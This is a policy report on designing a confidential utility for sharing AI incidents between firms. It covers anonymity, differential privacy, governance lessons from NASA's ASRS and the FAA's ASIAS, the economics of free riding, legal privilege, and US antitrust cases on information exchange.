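| Harm | About 60 customers and €180,000 in fraud above the normal level, over six days | Estimated |
| Exposure | 100,000 to 500,000 payments screened | Known |
| Severity | Actual harm 2 out of 5, worst plausible harm 4 out of 5 | Estimated |
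| Detection | An analyst noticed the fall in held payments; no automatic alert | Known |
| Cause | Version 4.3 seems to treat a missing device history as a sign of low risk | Estimated |
| Fix | The bank returned to version 4.2; the supplier has not yet corrected 4.3 | Known |
| Already public? | No | Estimated |
| Check for other members | Run one day's payments through both versions and compare how many each one holds | Known |

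Under the OECD's categories, this is a "failure to act". The framework gives the example of a fraud detector that fails to flag suspicious payments. The €180,000 is an estimate because the bank had to subtract the fraud it would have missed anyway. Losses were about €35,000 a day for six days, instead of the usual €5,000. The incident exceeds two of the DORA thresholds, those for cost and duration. If the other three banks lost similar amounts, the fault cost the group about €720,000.

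The check in the last row matters most to the other members. A bank can run this check in an afternoon, even if the bank doesn't understand the cause or the supplier disputes it. The exposure row gives a range because exact payment volumes could be competitively sensitive.

### How far anonymity goes

The utility removes the bank's name before it circulates the record. An outsider who knows only the list of 60 members would have a 1 in 60 chance of guessing the source. But the record names the supplier's model. If the outsider knows which six members use that model, the chance rises to 1 in 6. If only two of those six have business customers in Portugal, it rises to 1 in 2.

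If k members fit every detail in the record, and all are equally likely to have sent it, a guess at the sender is right with probability 1/k. The size of the whole pool hardly matters. If it grew to 600 banks and none of the new members used this model, the chance would still be one in two. The chance can also be higher, because the candidates are seldom equally likely. If one of the two banks is three times as likely to have had the incident, perhaps because it screens more payments, a guess at that bank is right three times in four.

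Members can identify the bank that wrote a record more easily than outsiders can. The other bank with business customers in Portugal knows it didn't write the record, so only one candidate remains. The supplier doesn't have to guess if its logs show which customers went back to version 4.2. Removing names can't protect a bank from its own supplier, so the bank would need a contract that forbids retaliation.

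A simple safeguard is to share a detail only if at least five members still fit the record with it included. The model's name could stay, since six banks use it, but "Portugal" would become "Europe", much as ORX replaces countries with regions. The utility has to check the details in combination, because two details that each fit several banks may together fit only one.

Free text needs the same check. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from aggregated data and from data with the names removed. A bank's own name for a product, if left in a description, can identify the bank despite all the other precautions.

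### Adding noise to published counts

The utility might also publish totals, such as the number of fraud-screening failures in a quarter. These can identify a firm too, for example if the total rises from two to three in the quarter when one bank joins.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record from a published result. The utility adds random noise to the true count and publishes the sum. Suppose two databases, D and D′, are identical except that one contains an extra record. A publishing method M meets the standard if, for every possible set of results S,

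P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With ε = 1, adding one record can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A reader who gave even odds that a certain incident was in the database can therefore end up at most 73% sure, since 2.7/(1 + 2.7) is about 0.73.

One record changes a count by at most 1, so the utility can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution. This distribution is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, and its density at x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). Its variance is 2/ε², so its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1.

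If the true count is 3, the typical error is nearly half of it. The noise will add or subtract more than 2 about 14% of the time, so a true 3 could easily appear as a 1 or a 5. For a true count of 300, the typical error is less than 0.5%, which is too small to matter.

Hiding whether a bank contributed at all takes more noise than hiding one of its records. If a bank may have up to five records in the count, the noise must be five times as large, with a standard deviation of about 7. Publishing several counts from the same records also weakens the protection. For four counts, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 4, and the factor of 2.7 becomes about 55.

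Adding random noise can protect large annual totals, but it is almost useless for a pool of six developers. For small counts, the utility could publish "fewer than ten" or nothing. It can't protect individual records with noise, because a random change to a version number would make the warning wrong.

### Details that would help an attacker

A thief who reads the trigger in the fraud record learns that paying a new recipient from a device with no history will probably work at any bank still running version 4.3. The OECD framework has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident, the field that both engineers and attackers would value most. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws is itself a target. Their system avoids the problem by not storing reports centrally, but an incident utility has to keep records to compare them.

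The utility can delay sharing the dangerous details. In the fraud case, members lose little by waiting, because the utility can use the first warning to advise them to return to version 4.2 or compare the two versions, and neither step requires knowing the trigger. The utility can share the trigger once all six banks are safe. The delay needs a time limit, like Project Zero's 90 days.

Redaction means replacing a detail with a vaguer one, for example by writing "one type of missing input" instead of naming the device history. This works if members can protect themselves without the exact detail, but it works badly for a jailbreak with no known fix, because a firm needs the actual prompts to test its own model.

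In that case the utility can restrict access. Named engineers at the six banks and the supplier could see the full trigger, while the other 54 members read a summary. The utility could also keep the prompts to itself, run them on a member's system at the member's request, and return only the result. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could leak the details, but also fewer who could spot a connection with a fault in another product.

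The record shows whether the problem is public, because secrecy serves no purpose once attackers know how to trigger the problem. If criminals are already exploiting it, every member should get the full trigger at once.

A utility should refuse some material. Possessing or sending sexual images of children may be a crime even when they are evidence of a model's failure. Longpre and colleagues therefore begin their form with a question about such material and direct anyone who answers yes to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. The bank should also keep customers' personal data out of the record. An engineer at another firm can test for the fault with invented payments, and leaving the data out means that thieves who break into the utility can't steal it.

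## Who runs the utility, who may join and why firms would contribute

A bank that files a record like the one above gives the utility's staff its name, its losses and a complaint about a supplier it still depends on. Before filing, it will want to know who employs those staff, who else can read their files and what the bank gets in return.

### Four ways to organise the exchange

Firms can exchange records directly or through an industry association, an independent non-profit, or a body that a government runs or backs. The legal form matters less than who controls the board. For example, ORX and FS-ISAC are non-profits that work for their members, so they belong with the associations in this table.

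| | Direct exchange | Industry association | Independent non-profit | Government-run or government-backed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Each firm decides what to tell whom | A board of member firms | A board on which members lack a majority | An agency, sometimes with an industry board |
| Funding | Each firm's staff time | Members' fees | Fees, grants or contracts | Taxes |
| Staff who see raw records | Engineers at the other firm | The association's staff, perhaps on loan from members | The non-profit's staff | Officials or their contractors |
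| Speed | Minutes, between people who know each other | Hours for a warning, months for statistics | Similar to an association | Quick where software does the work, slow where officials must approve a release |
| Trust | High between a few people, and lost when they leave | High among members, lower among outsiders | Depends on its contracts and its record | Low if the same agency can punish the contributor |
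| Main conflict of interest | The recipient may compete with the sender | Large members can write rules that suit them | It needs to please whoever renews its funding | It may want the records for enforcement |
| Example | Carriers' warnings about SIM boxes | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | AIS |

Direct exchange between firms is the quickest to start, and two engineers who trust each other may need nothing more. But each pair of firms needs its own relationship, so six firms need 15 and sixty need 1,770. Nobody sees all the records, either, so four banks could each mention the same fault to a different contact without anyone noticing the pattern.

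An association can spot a pattern in reported incidents. Its members will probably accept its rules because they wrote them, but non-members have less reason to. A board of AI developers might decide not to tell banks about a fault until a fix is ready, while a board of banks might share a working jailbreak too widely.

An independent non-profit has no product to protect, but it can still lose its contributors' trust. In 2003 the software company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, the government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, saying that CERT had given third parties, including potential competitors, details of flaws NGSS had reported (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*). A promise of neutrality is worth little unless the contract also states exactly who receives a record and when.

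*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes insurers as hosts. They could gather detailed data from many firms at once, but they also set premiums, so a member may fear that reporting near misses will raise its premiums. An insurer would have to keep its pricing staff away from the records and convince members that it had done so.

A government can pay for a service that firms wouldn't fund, and keep it free for small firms. But firms hold back information when officials are listening, as the telecom companies showed. Aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by having the regulator pay while another organization keeps the files.

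### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

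The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting programme within months. But pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the FAA agreed to fund a new system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and reward people for reporting, while NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, would run it as a neutral third party. The ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

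Anyone involved in a flight can file a report, including mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise dangers that a clerk would miss. They put every report into a broad category but analyse only some in full, and they combine several accounts of one event into a single record. They can phone the reporter if something is unclear. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, delete their own copy of those details and destroy the original report. Only the anonymous version goes into the public database.

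This lets analysts ask questions and leaves nothing that could later expose the reporter. NASA says that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. An AI utility could copy the procedure, but if members must contribute to keep their access, it would need a record that a bank, for example, filed a report in March, even after deleting the information that links the bank to that report. A separate tally of submissions would be enough for this.

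ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year the total had reached 2,068,784. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from these reports, one for every 278. Staff at an AI utility should likewise expect to read many routine reports to find the few that need urgent action.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it passed on a warning about confusing markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. An AI supplier warned by a utility might be just as cooperative. If it isn't, the utility can only tell its members, who can stop using the product.

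The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is only a partial model for sharing AI incidents. It mostly receives reports from individuals, whose main fear is losing a licence, and the FAA alone can remove most of that fear. Firms that report AI failures worry about how customers, shareholders and several regulators will react, and no single agency can reassure them about all of these.

### ASIAS and the warning signs over Washington

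In 2007 the FAA and the industry added a system for companies, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and their crews' safety reports. The FAA pays for the system, and MITRE, which also runs the confidential exchange for AI incidents, handles the data. Operators trust MITRE as a third party partly because it is a non-profit, according to Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017).

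Under ASIAS's published principles, members contribute voluntarily, keep ownership of their data and can't directly view one another's data. Nobody may use the data for punishment. In return for contributing, members get studies of hazards and benchmarks that compare an airline with an anonymous average. The membership list on the ASIAS website has nearly 300 entries, including 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators, four manufacturers and 15 universities.

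Under the governance ASIAS described earlier, an executive board had to authorise each analysis. The board included aircraft operators, manufacturers, government agencies and labour groups. Airlines are more willing to hand over flight data if they know nobody will search it for embarrassing material. But the rule could also slow the search for a danger the board hasn't thought of.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found many earlier warning signs. According to its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Position data showed that from late 2021 to the end of 2024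 helicopters and aeroplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. Many of these encounters were probably routine, with pilots keeping each other in sight, but they showed how much the airport relied on pilots doing so.

ASIAS could have obtained the position data but did not actively monitor it. The airline, PSA, belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see this data, and the army wasn't a member. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Better access alone might not have prevented the accident, since the FAA had most of the data and still missed the risk. The agency had also turned down local controllers' proposals to move the helicopter route.

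An AI utility could easily fail in the same way. Its founders should assign a named analyst to look for patterns that no member has asked about, and should notify firms that may be causing trouble without knowing it. For example, a lender's AI agent might repeatedly confuse another bank's system while seeming to the lender to work normally. Members also need to agree on a common definition of what to count. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and that no standard definition existed.

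The ASIAS model still looks like the best starting point for a pool that includes both developers and deployers. A non-profit would hold the records, members would share control of the rules, and no firm could browse another's files. Members' fees should cover at least the basic service, so that a change of government can't close it.

### Who may join and who votes

The entry rules should be objective and the same for every firm, because shutting out a rival without good reason can itself break competition law. A firm could join if it builds or uses the kind of AI systems the pool covers, can keep the records secure, names a responsible contact and accepts limits on how it uses what it reads. *AI Security Priorities* also recommends a clear boundary between safety work and commercial coordination.

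Small firms need a simpler way to join, since a credit union with two compliance officers can't complete long forms. Aviation shows that small firms will join if membership is cheap. AeroSafety World (2015) reported that operators of business aircraft were joining ASIAS, the US program for sharing aviation safety data, as full members at minimal cost, and that 15 had joined by that August. An AI incident pool would also benefit from including small firms, because they often use the same models as large firms in ways the supplier didn't expect.

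| Member | Contributes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Full records of faults in its models, with fixes | Full records about its own models, summaries about other developers' |
| Large deployer | Full records and a range for how much it uses each system | Full records about systems it uses, summaries of the rest |
| Small deployer | Short notices, directly or through its ISAC | Warnings and tests, plus full records if it files full records |

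Voting is harder to settle. In a pool of six developers and sixty deployers, one vote per firm would give the developers 9% of the votes. The deployers could vote to circulate every jailbreak on the day it was found. If votes were proportional to fees, and fees to AI revenue, the developers might control every decision. Requiring a majority within each group for changes to the general rules would prevent both outcomes but risk deadlock.

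Staff can decide on access to individual records under published criteria, with an appeal to directors who don't work for any member. Members shouldn't vote on access, because a vote takes days and gives firms a chance to trade favours. Staff should hear objections from the supplier of a faulty model, but the supplier shouldn't control when the warning about it goes out.

The utility also has to find those staff, and *AI Security Priorities* points out that few people know both machine learning and cybersecurity. Members could lend their own experts, but an engineer on loan from a developer would return to work there after a year of reading about its rivals' weaknesses. Permanent staff cost more but are safer. If the utility borrows people, it should not give them access to records about their employer's competitors.

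### What a pool gains over waiting alone

Suppose six firms each have a certain type of failure 0.2 times a year on average, at random and independently of one another. A single firm then waits an average of 1/0.2 = 5 years for its first case. If the six firms pool their reports, they see 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 cases a year and wait an average of 1/1.2 of a year, or ten months, for the first. The chance of seeing at least one case within a year rises from 18% for a single firm (1 − e^−0.2) to 70% for the pool (1 − e^−1.2).

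When the first case arrives, the other five firms can learn from it before a similar one happens to them. Each new member shortens the average wait for that first case by less than the one before. Going from one firm to six shortens it by 50 months, while going from six to sixty shortens it by another nine.

These figures assume that the firms' failures are independent. Suppose instead that all six firms use the same model, and that the failure comes from a bad update, which the supplier releases 0.2 times a year on average. The pool would then wait an average of five years for its first case, as long as a single firm would, because six members would no longer give it six separate chances to see the problem early. The update would then affect all six firms.

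In that case sharing can only provide lead time, the time between the first firm noticing the fault and the others noticing it themselves. Say the six firms would discover the fault after 1, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 days without a warning. If the utility sends a warning on day 2, the other five find out 1, 3, 6, 11 and 18 days sooner, a total of 39 days. If it doesn't send the warning until day 8, only two firms benefit, and the total falls to 17 days. In an event as fast as the CrowdStrike outage, firms would gain almost nothing from sharing.

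Most pools will have a mixture of separate and shared failures. If half of each firm's 0.2 failures a year come from causes that all six share, the pool will have 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 separate failures and 0.1 shared ones a year. The average wait for a new failure is then about 17 months, compared with ten months if all failures were separate and five years if all were shared. A pool whose members use varied systems will find new failures sooner, although a warning from a firm with an identical system is more likely to apply.

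### Why no firm shares alone

Suppose a firm that shares its records is 3 units worse off because of staff time, legal advice and risk, while each of the five other firms gains 1 unit. The group as a whole still gains 5 − 3 = 2 units. The table shows what one firm ends up with.

| | If the other five share | If nobody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |
| It keeps quiet, with open access | 5 | 0 |
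| It keeps quiet, under a rule of no contribution, no access | 0 | 0 |

With open access, the firm does better by not sharing, whatever the others do. All six reason this way, so nobody shares and everyone gets 0, although each would get 2 if they all shared. If a firm must contribute to get access, as at ORX, it gets 0 by not sharing while the others do, and 2 by sharing.

The rule doesn't get the pool started, because the first firm to share still loses 3. If k other firms contribute, joining them is worth k − 3, so a firm with three partners breaks even, and the pool needs five contributors before each gains. Founders can solve this with an agreement that takes effect only when the fifth firm signs. They can also reduce the loss from sharing. If shorter forms and better legal protection cut it from 3 to 1, three contributors would be enough.

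If the utility shares nothing with non-contributors, a hospital outside the pool might injure a patient through a fault already recorded in it. The utility should therefore send urgent warnings to everyone. But a contributor's net benefit is 2, so firms lose their reason to contribute if the free warnings are worth 2 or more.

Some members will also submit trivial records to satisfy the rule. The utility could give credit for other useful work, such as running a suggested test and reporting the result. This would also let a firm with no failures of its own earn access honestly.

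### What the economic models add

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Firm 1 spends x₁. It also benefits from a fraction θ₂ of firm 2's spending x₂, where θ₂ is 0 if firm 2 shares nothing and 1 if it shares everything. Firm 1 picks x₁ to minimise its total expected cost:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L + x₁

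Here P is the probability of a breach and L is the loss if one happens. In the simplest version of the model, knowledge from the partner protects firm 1 as much as its own spending does. If each firm would spend 10 without sharing, and both share half of what they know, each needs to spend only 6.67, because 6.67 plus half of the other's 6.67 makes 10. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

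If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 goes back to spending 10. Half of that still benefits firm 1, which can spend 5 instead of 6.67, saving 1.67. Firm 2 has the same incentive to stop sharing, and Gordon and colleagues show that when firms choose freely how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing.

They also found that sharing can make a firm less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than its expected losses increase. Its customers might not be better off, since the model counts only losses to the firms. Similarly, a bank that relies on a pool's warnings might test its own chatbot less, so the utility should monitor whether members keep finding faults themselves.

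Their remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy. The subsidy equals the losses the other firm would expect if both shared fully and spent the ideal amount. Each firm would then care about the other's losses as much as its own. To set the payments, the pool would have to know every member's possible losses and how spending reduces its risk. No AI utility will know all this, so a simple access rule is more practical.

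Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by adding customers and prices. In their model, sharing makes the industry's products more secure, which attracts more buyers. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does too, whereas in the earlier model it would cut back. The gains are greater when firms are larger and compete more closely. Part of the firms' gain comes from weaker price competition, but society in the model is still better off with sharing than without it.

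This depends on the extra demand outweighing the harm a firm suffers when its problems leak out, which is uncertain for AI. If news of a chatbot's failure gets out, the firm that admitted it may simply lose customers to a rival's chatbot. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms have less incentive to share when the information lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can use the saving to cut its prices.

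Their model supports having founders commit early, because both firms end up sharing more when one publicly commits to sharing before the other joins. Firms that decide together how much to share also come closer to what is best for society than firms that decide separately, provided they don't use the meetings to fix prices. The model assumes that what firms share is true, which a real utility would have to check.

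Gal-Or and Ghose called for studies of how much ISAC members share. Later research includes more modelling, such as *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, which simulates the decisions of managers and security staff in each organisation. AIS offers something closer to a field test. It had open access and attracted few contributors, much as Gordon and colleagues would predict. It is a poor test of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which firms compete for the same customers, because AIS participants come from many industries and include government agencies.

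### Lawsuits and lost privilege

Much of the downside of sharing is legal risk, and a good deal of that risk is unrelated to competition law. A customer who sues an American bank over a faulty AI decision can demand relevant documents from the bank, in a process called discovery, and can also subpoena the utility. Members' promises of confidentiality don't override a court order, and an incident record may show when the bank learned of the fault and how serious it thought the fault was.

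The utility can reduce this risk by deleting the link between a record and its sender once staff have no more questions, as ASRS does. It must make this routine policy from the start, because destroying evidence when a lawsuit is already expected can itself bring penalties. Legislators can go further by protecting reports from discovery. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for reports that hospitals prepare for certain safety organisations, while leaving patients' original medical records available to courts.

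Either remedy makes it harder for an injured customer to prove that the bank knew. Keeping the original logs open to courts reduces this harm, but the customer's lawyer still has to know which logs to ask for, without seeing the protected report that would have identified them.

Firms also worry about losing legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a serious failure, and a firm that sends their analysis to sixty other firms will usually lose the privilege. Even a report that stays inside the firm may not be privileged. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to give a consultant's report on its data breach to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if no one had sued.

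A firm can write two documents, one in which engineers describe the facts for the pool and another for its lawyers' advice. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the firm gives up little by sharing them. But the frankest discussion of what went wrong may end up in the lawyers' file, and a firm could move everything embarrassing there. The utility should therefore send back any record that describes a failure but omits what the engineers found.

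### Secrets, customers' data and share prices

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement and restricted access will often be enough, although leaving out sensitive details is safer. For example, a bank can report that its fraud screen mishandles missing data without revealing how the screen weighs each factor. But if members can label anything a trade secret, they can hide ordinary mistakes. The utility therefore needs the right to ask why a detail is secret and to reject a record that contains too little information to be useful.

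Supplier contracts can also block sharing by forbidding customers to disclose how a model performs. *AI Security Priorities* lists such restrictions among the barriers to remove. Before signing, a bank should negotiate the right to report faults to the pool. Otherwise the supplier can keep a dangerous defect quiet by threatening to sue customers who report it.

Prompts and logs often contain customers' names, finances or medical details. Even after a firm removes the names, EU and UK data protection law can still apply if someone could identify the customers. Sharing invented test cases avoids most of the problem, but other members then can't check whether the fault hurt older people or women more than others. The firm that had the incident should check this itself and share the result. It must also keep the original data long enough to tell the people affected, because the utility won't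 know who they are.

Listed companies also have duties to investors. If a company tells the pool on Monday about a failure that will wipe out its quarterly profit, and tells the market on Friday, staff at other members could trade on the news before Friday. A high severity score might later help shareholders show that managers understood the problem before they disclosed it. Before filing a full record, the company should decide whether investors need to know, and members should forbid anyone who has read a confidential record from trading on it. Even then, some people will know before the public does, and companies may be tempted to score their own incidents too low.

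### What regulators may do with an admission

A record can amount to an admission that the firm broke a rule. ASRS deals with this through a limited waiver. The FAA may still find that a pilot who reported to NASA committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified.
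- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

An AI regulator could offer firms similar terms. Some careless firms would escape punishment, but the exclusions would rule out deliberate and repeat offenders, and the deadline would stop firms from waiting to report until they were about to be caught. The waiver would bind only the regulator that granted it, so a bank whose chatbot leaked customers' data in ten countries might need the same waiver from ten data protection authorities and its banking supervisors.

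When a government body holds the records, journalists and competitors may be able to request them under freedom of information law. On 28 October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that protects information shared through the US Aviation Safety Team, the partnership that oversees ASIAS. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the order generally exempts from disclosure safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that participants outside the FAA submit voluntarily. The protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish anonymous or combined data.

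The FAA argued that without confidentiality, participants might withhold sensitive information, leaving the agency less able to spot new hazards. But confidentiality also deprives the public of a way to find out whether an industry and its regulator ignored a danger they had discussed for years. An AI utility could reduce that loss by regularly publishing incident totals and by naming, in its founding agreement, an outside investigator who may open the files after a serious accident.

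## When sharing incidents can break US antitrust law

Regulators' waivers and anonymous records don't protect firms if the exchange itself is unlawful. US antitrust law restricts what rivals may tell each other, and customers, suppliers, excluded competitors, states and the federal government can sue over a violation. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

### Agreement and restraint

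Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement between separate firms. A developer that postpones a model because its own tests alarmed it has agreed with nobody, even if a rival notices and postpones its model too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that described little more than such parallel behaviour. Members of an incident pool can't deny that they agreed to exchange records, because they signed a contract to do so. They have to show that the exchange doesn't restrain trade.

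Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. The main examples are fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up customers. The Justice Department can prosecute these as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which, as Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains, weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The Supreme Court described the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

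1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The defendants show a benefit to competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff shows that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Members of an incident pool have a good justification at step 2, since firms that learn from each other's failures can make safer products. The outcome at step 3 depends on what the records contain. If members could have protected themselves without knowing when a developer's next model was coming out, they will struggle to justify sharing the release date.

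### Five cases on shared data

*American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921) concerned 365 hardwood producers that accounted for about a third of national output. They sent daily sales reports to their association, which sent back a weekly list of every sale, with the price and the buyer's name. The association's manager also urged them not to overproduce. The Supreme Court ruled that the members were acting together to restrict output and raise prices.

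Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States*, the Court allowed an information exchange among 22 firms that had about 70% of their market. Their association circulated average costs and figures on completed sales, and made its statistics available to non-members. The government had not proved any agreement on prices. The flooring makers' larger market share made their exchange more suspect than the hardwood producers', but the information they exchanged was much less useful for coordinating.

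*United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) involved 18 companies that supplied about 90% of the cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States. When one company asked another for the last price it had charged or quoted a particular customer, the other usually shared it and expected the same in return. The companies had not agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court still found a violation. The boxes were nearly identical, and a few sellers dominated the market.

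Suppose two firms both charge $100 for a batch of boxes. One secretly offers a customer a price of $90 to win the order. If its rival can find out with a phone call, the rival matches the offer the same day and the first firm gains nothing from the discount. Both firms learn that cutting prices is pointless, and customers keep paying $100.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check whether a customer really had a lower offer. They said they needed the calls to comply with a law against price discrimination. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the calls on that ground, so an exchange can be challenged even if its purpose is respectable. But the Court also said that exchanging prices is not illegal per se and can make a market more competitive. The structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most in judging an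 exchange.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court applied these ideas to pay. The plaintiff said that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, which employed 80–90% of the relevant specialists, had exchanged current salaries and future pay budgets through a consultant. According to the plaintiff, some of the results covered groups of only three companies, and the firms met regularly to discuss the data but didn't show it to employees. The court let the case go ahead even though the plaintiff didn't claim that the firms had agreed on what to pay, because the exchange alone could break Section 1.

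The oil companies were buyers of labour. Sixty banks that buy AI models are in a similar position, so they could break antitrust law by comparing what they pay their supplier, even if they never discuss what they charge for loans.

The factors that emerge from these cases are roughly as follows.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Many firms, each with a small share | A few firms with most of the sales |
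| Age | Completed events, months old | Current figures or future plans |
| Detail | Averages across many firms | Single transactions or identifiable firms |
| Subject | Technical facts | Prices, costs, output or pay |
| Audience | Customers or the public can see it | Only rivals can see it |

An AI incident warning has to be recent and specific to be useful, and both qualities increase the antitrust risk of sharing it. Its subject makes it defensible. Learning that a fraud screen misreads missing data, for example, does little to help a bank raise its loan prices.

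Keeping the data confidential counts against an incident pool, because the hardwood producers and the oil companies also kept their data from the people they traded with. An incident pool has a better reason for secrecy than they did, but only for records that would help attackers. A pool that includes developers and their customers is easier to defend than one for developers alone, because the customers see the warnings too. Publishing totals would also make the pool easier to defend.

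Market concentration is a particular problem for developers. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes chips, cloud infrastructure and large language models as largely controlled by a few companies. Felstead also sees signs of concentration, but notes that others dispute them. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Sixty equal firms score about 167, and six equal firms score about 1,667. If the six have shares of 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5%, the score is 2,150. US enforcers' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. No such threshold exists for information exchange, but a court would probably look much harder at an exchange among six developers than at one among sixty banks.

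### Agri Stats, RealPage and the third party in the middle

Having an independent body collect the data doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which gathered figures on prices, costs and output from meat processors. The department said Agri Stats' clients accounted for more than 90% of American chicken sales. Agri Stats removed the names from the data, but according to the department, processors could often identify the companies anyway. The department also accused Agri Stats of refusing to sell the reports to meat buyers and of encouraging processors to use them to raise prices. A judge declined to dismiss the case in May 2024.

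An incident utility would share some of these features, including frequent reports with names removed and a closed membership. The most important difference is that its data would be about AI incidents. Much of that difference would disappear if the utility started ranking its members by the cost of running their AI systems.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. RealPage's software took private rental data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to each of them, so the landlords didn't need to read each other's figures. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when its software sets a rent. Any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

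The RealPage case matters for any utility that analyses records and gives advice. A utility that tells lenders a credit model misjudges self-employed applicants is sharing a fact about the model, but recommending that every lender raise its minimum credit score by 20 points would influence whom they all lend to. Using an algorithm to produce that advice wouldn't reduce the legal risk. Both cases may have developed since the dates given here, so a pool's lawyers should check the court records before relying on either.

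### An incident record, field by field

Knowing why a competitor's product failed can help a firm fix its own product but does little to help it set prices, so the technical details in an incident record are fairly safe to share. The antitrust risk comes mostly from business facts that people add while explaining what happened.

| Field | Risk | What a rival could learn | Safer entry |
|---|---|---|---|
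| Cause | Low | How to avoid the same fault | The mechanism, without design secrets |
| Fix or workaround | Low | How to protect its own users | What works now |
| Detection and test | Low | How to find the fault | A test with invented data |
| System and version | Low if released | Which supplier a firm uses | The released version, without contract details |
| Harm | Medium | The firm's losses and costs | A range |
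| Exposure | Medium | How much business the firm does | A wide range, with exact figures only at the utility |
| Customers affected | High | Whom to approach with a better offer | Their number and type |
| Prices and contract terms | High | What to charge or pay | Nothing |
| Compute | High | The firm's capacity and costs | Nothing, or the type of technical fault |
| Release dates | High | How long it can put off its own launch | "Fixed", once the fix is out |
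| Unreleased capabilities | High | How far ahead or behind it is | A test for the danger, without the model's name or date |

Suppose a developer reports that its model confuses American and European dates, and that users should write out the name of the month until the fault is fixed. This is the useful part of the record. If the developer adds that it will fix the fault by retraining its next model on 20,000 extra chips, that this delays the launch from March to June, and that an airline has meanwhile negotiated a 15% discount, a rival learns about its capacity, its release plan, a customer's name and a price. The rival might then postpone its own launch, since nobody will overtake it before June.

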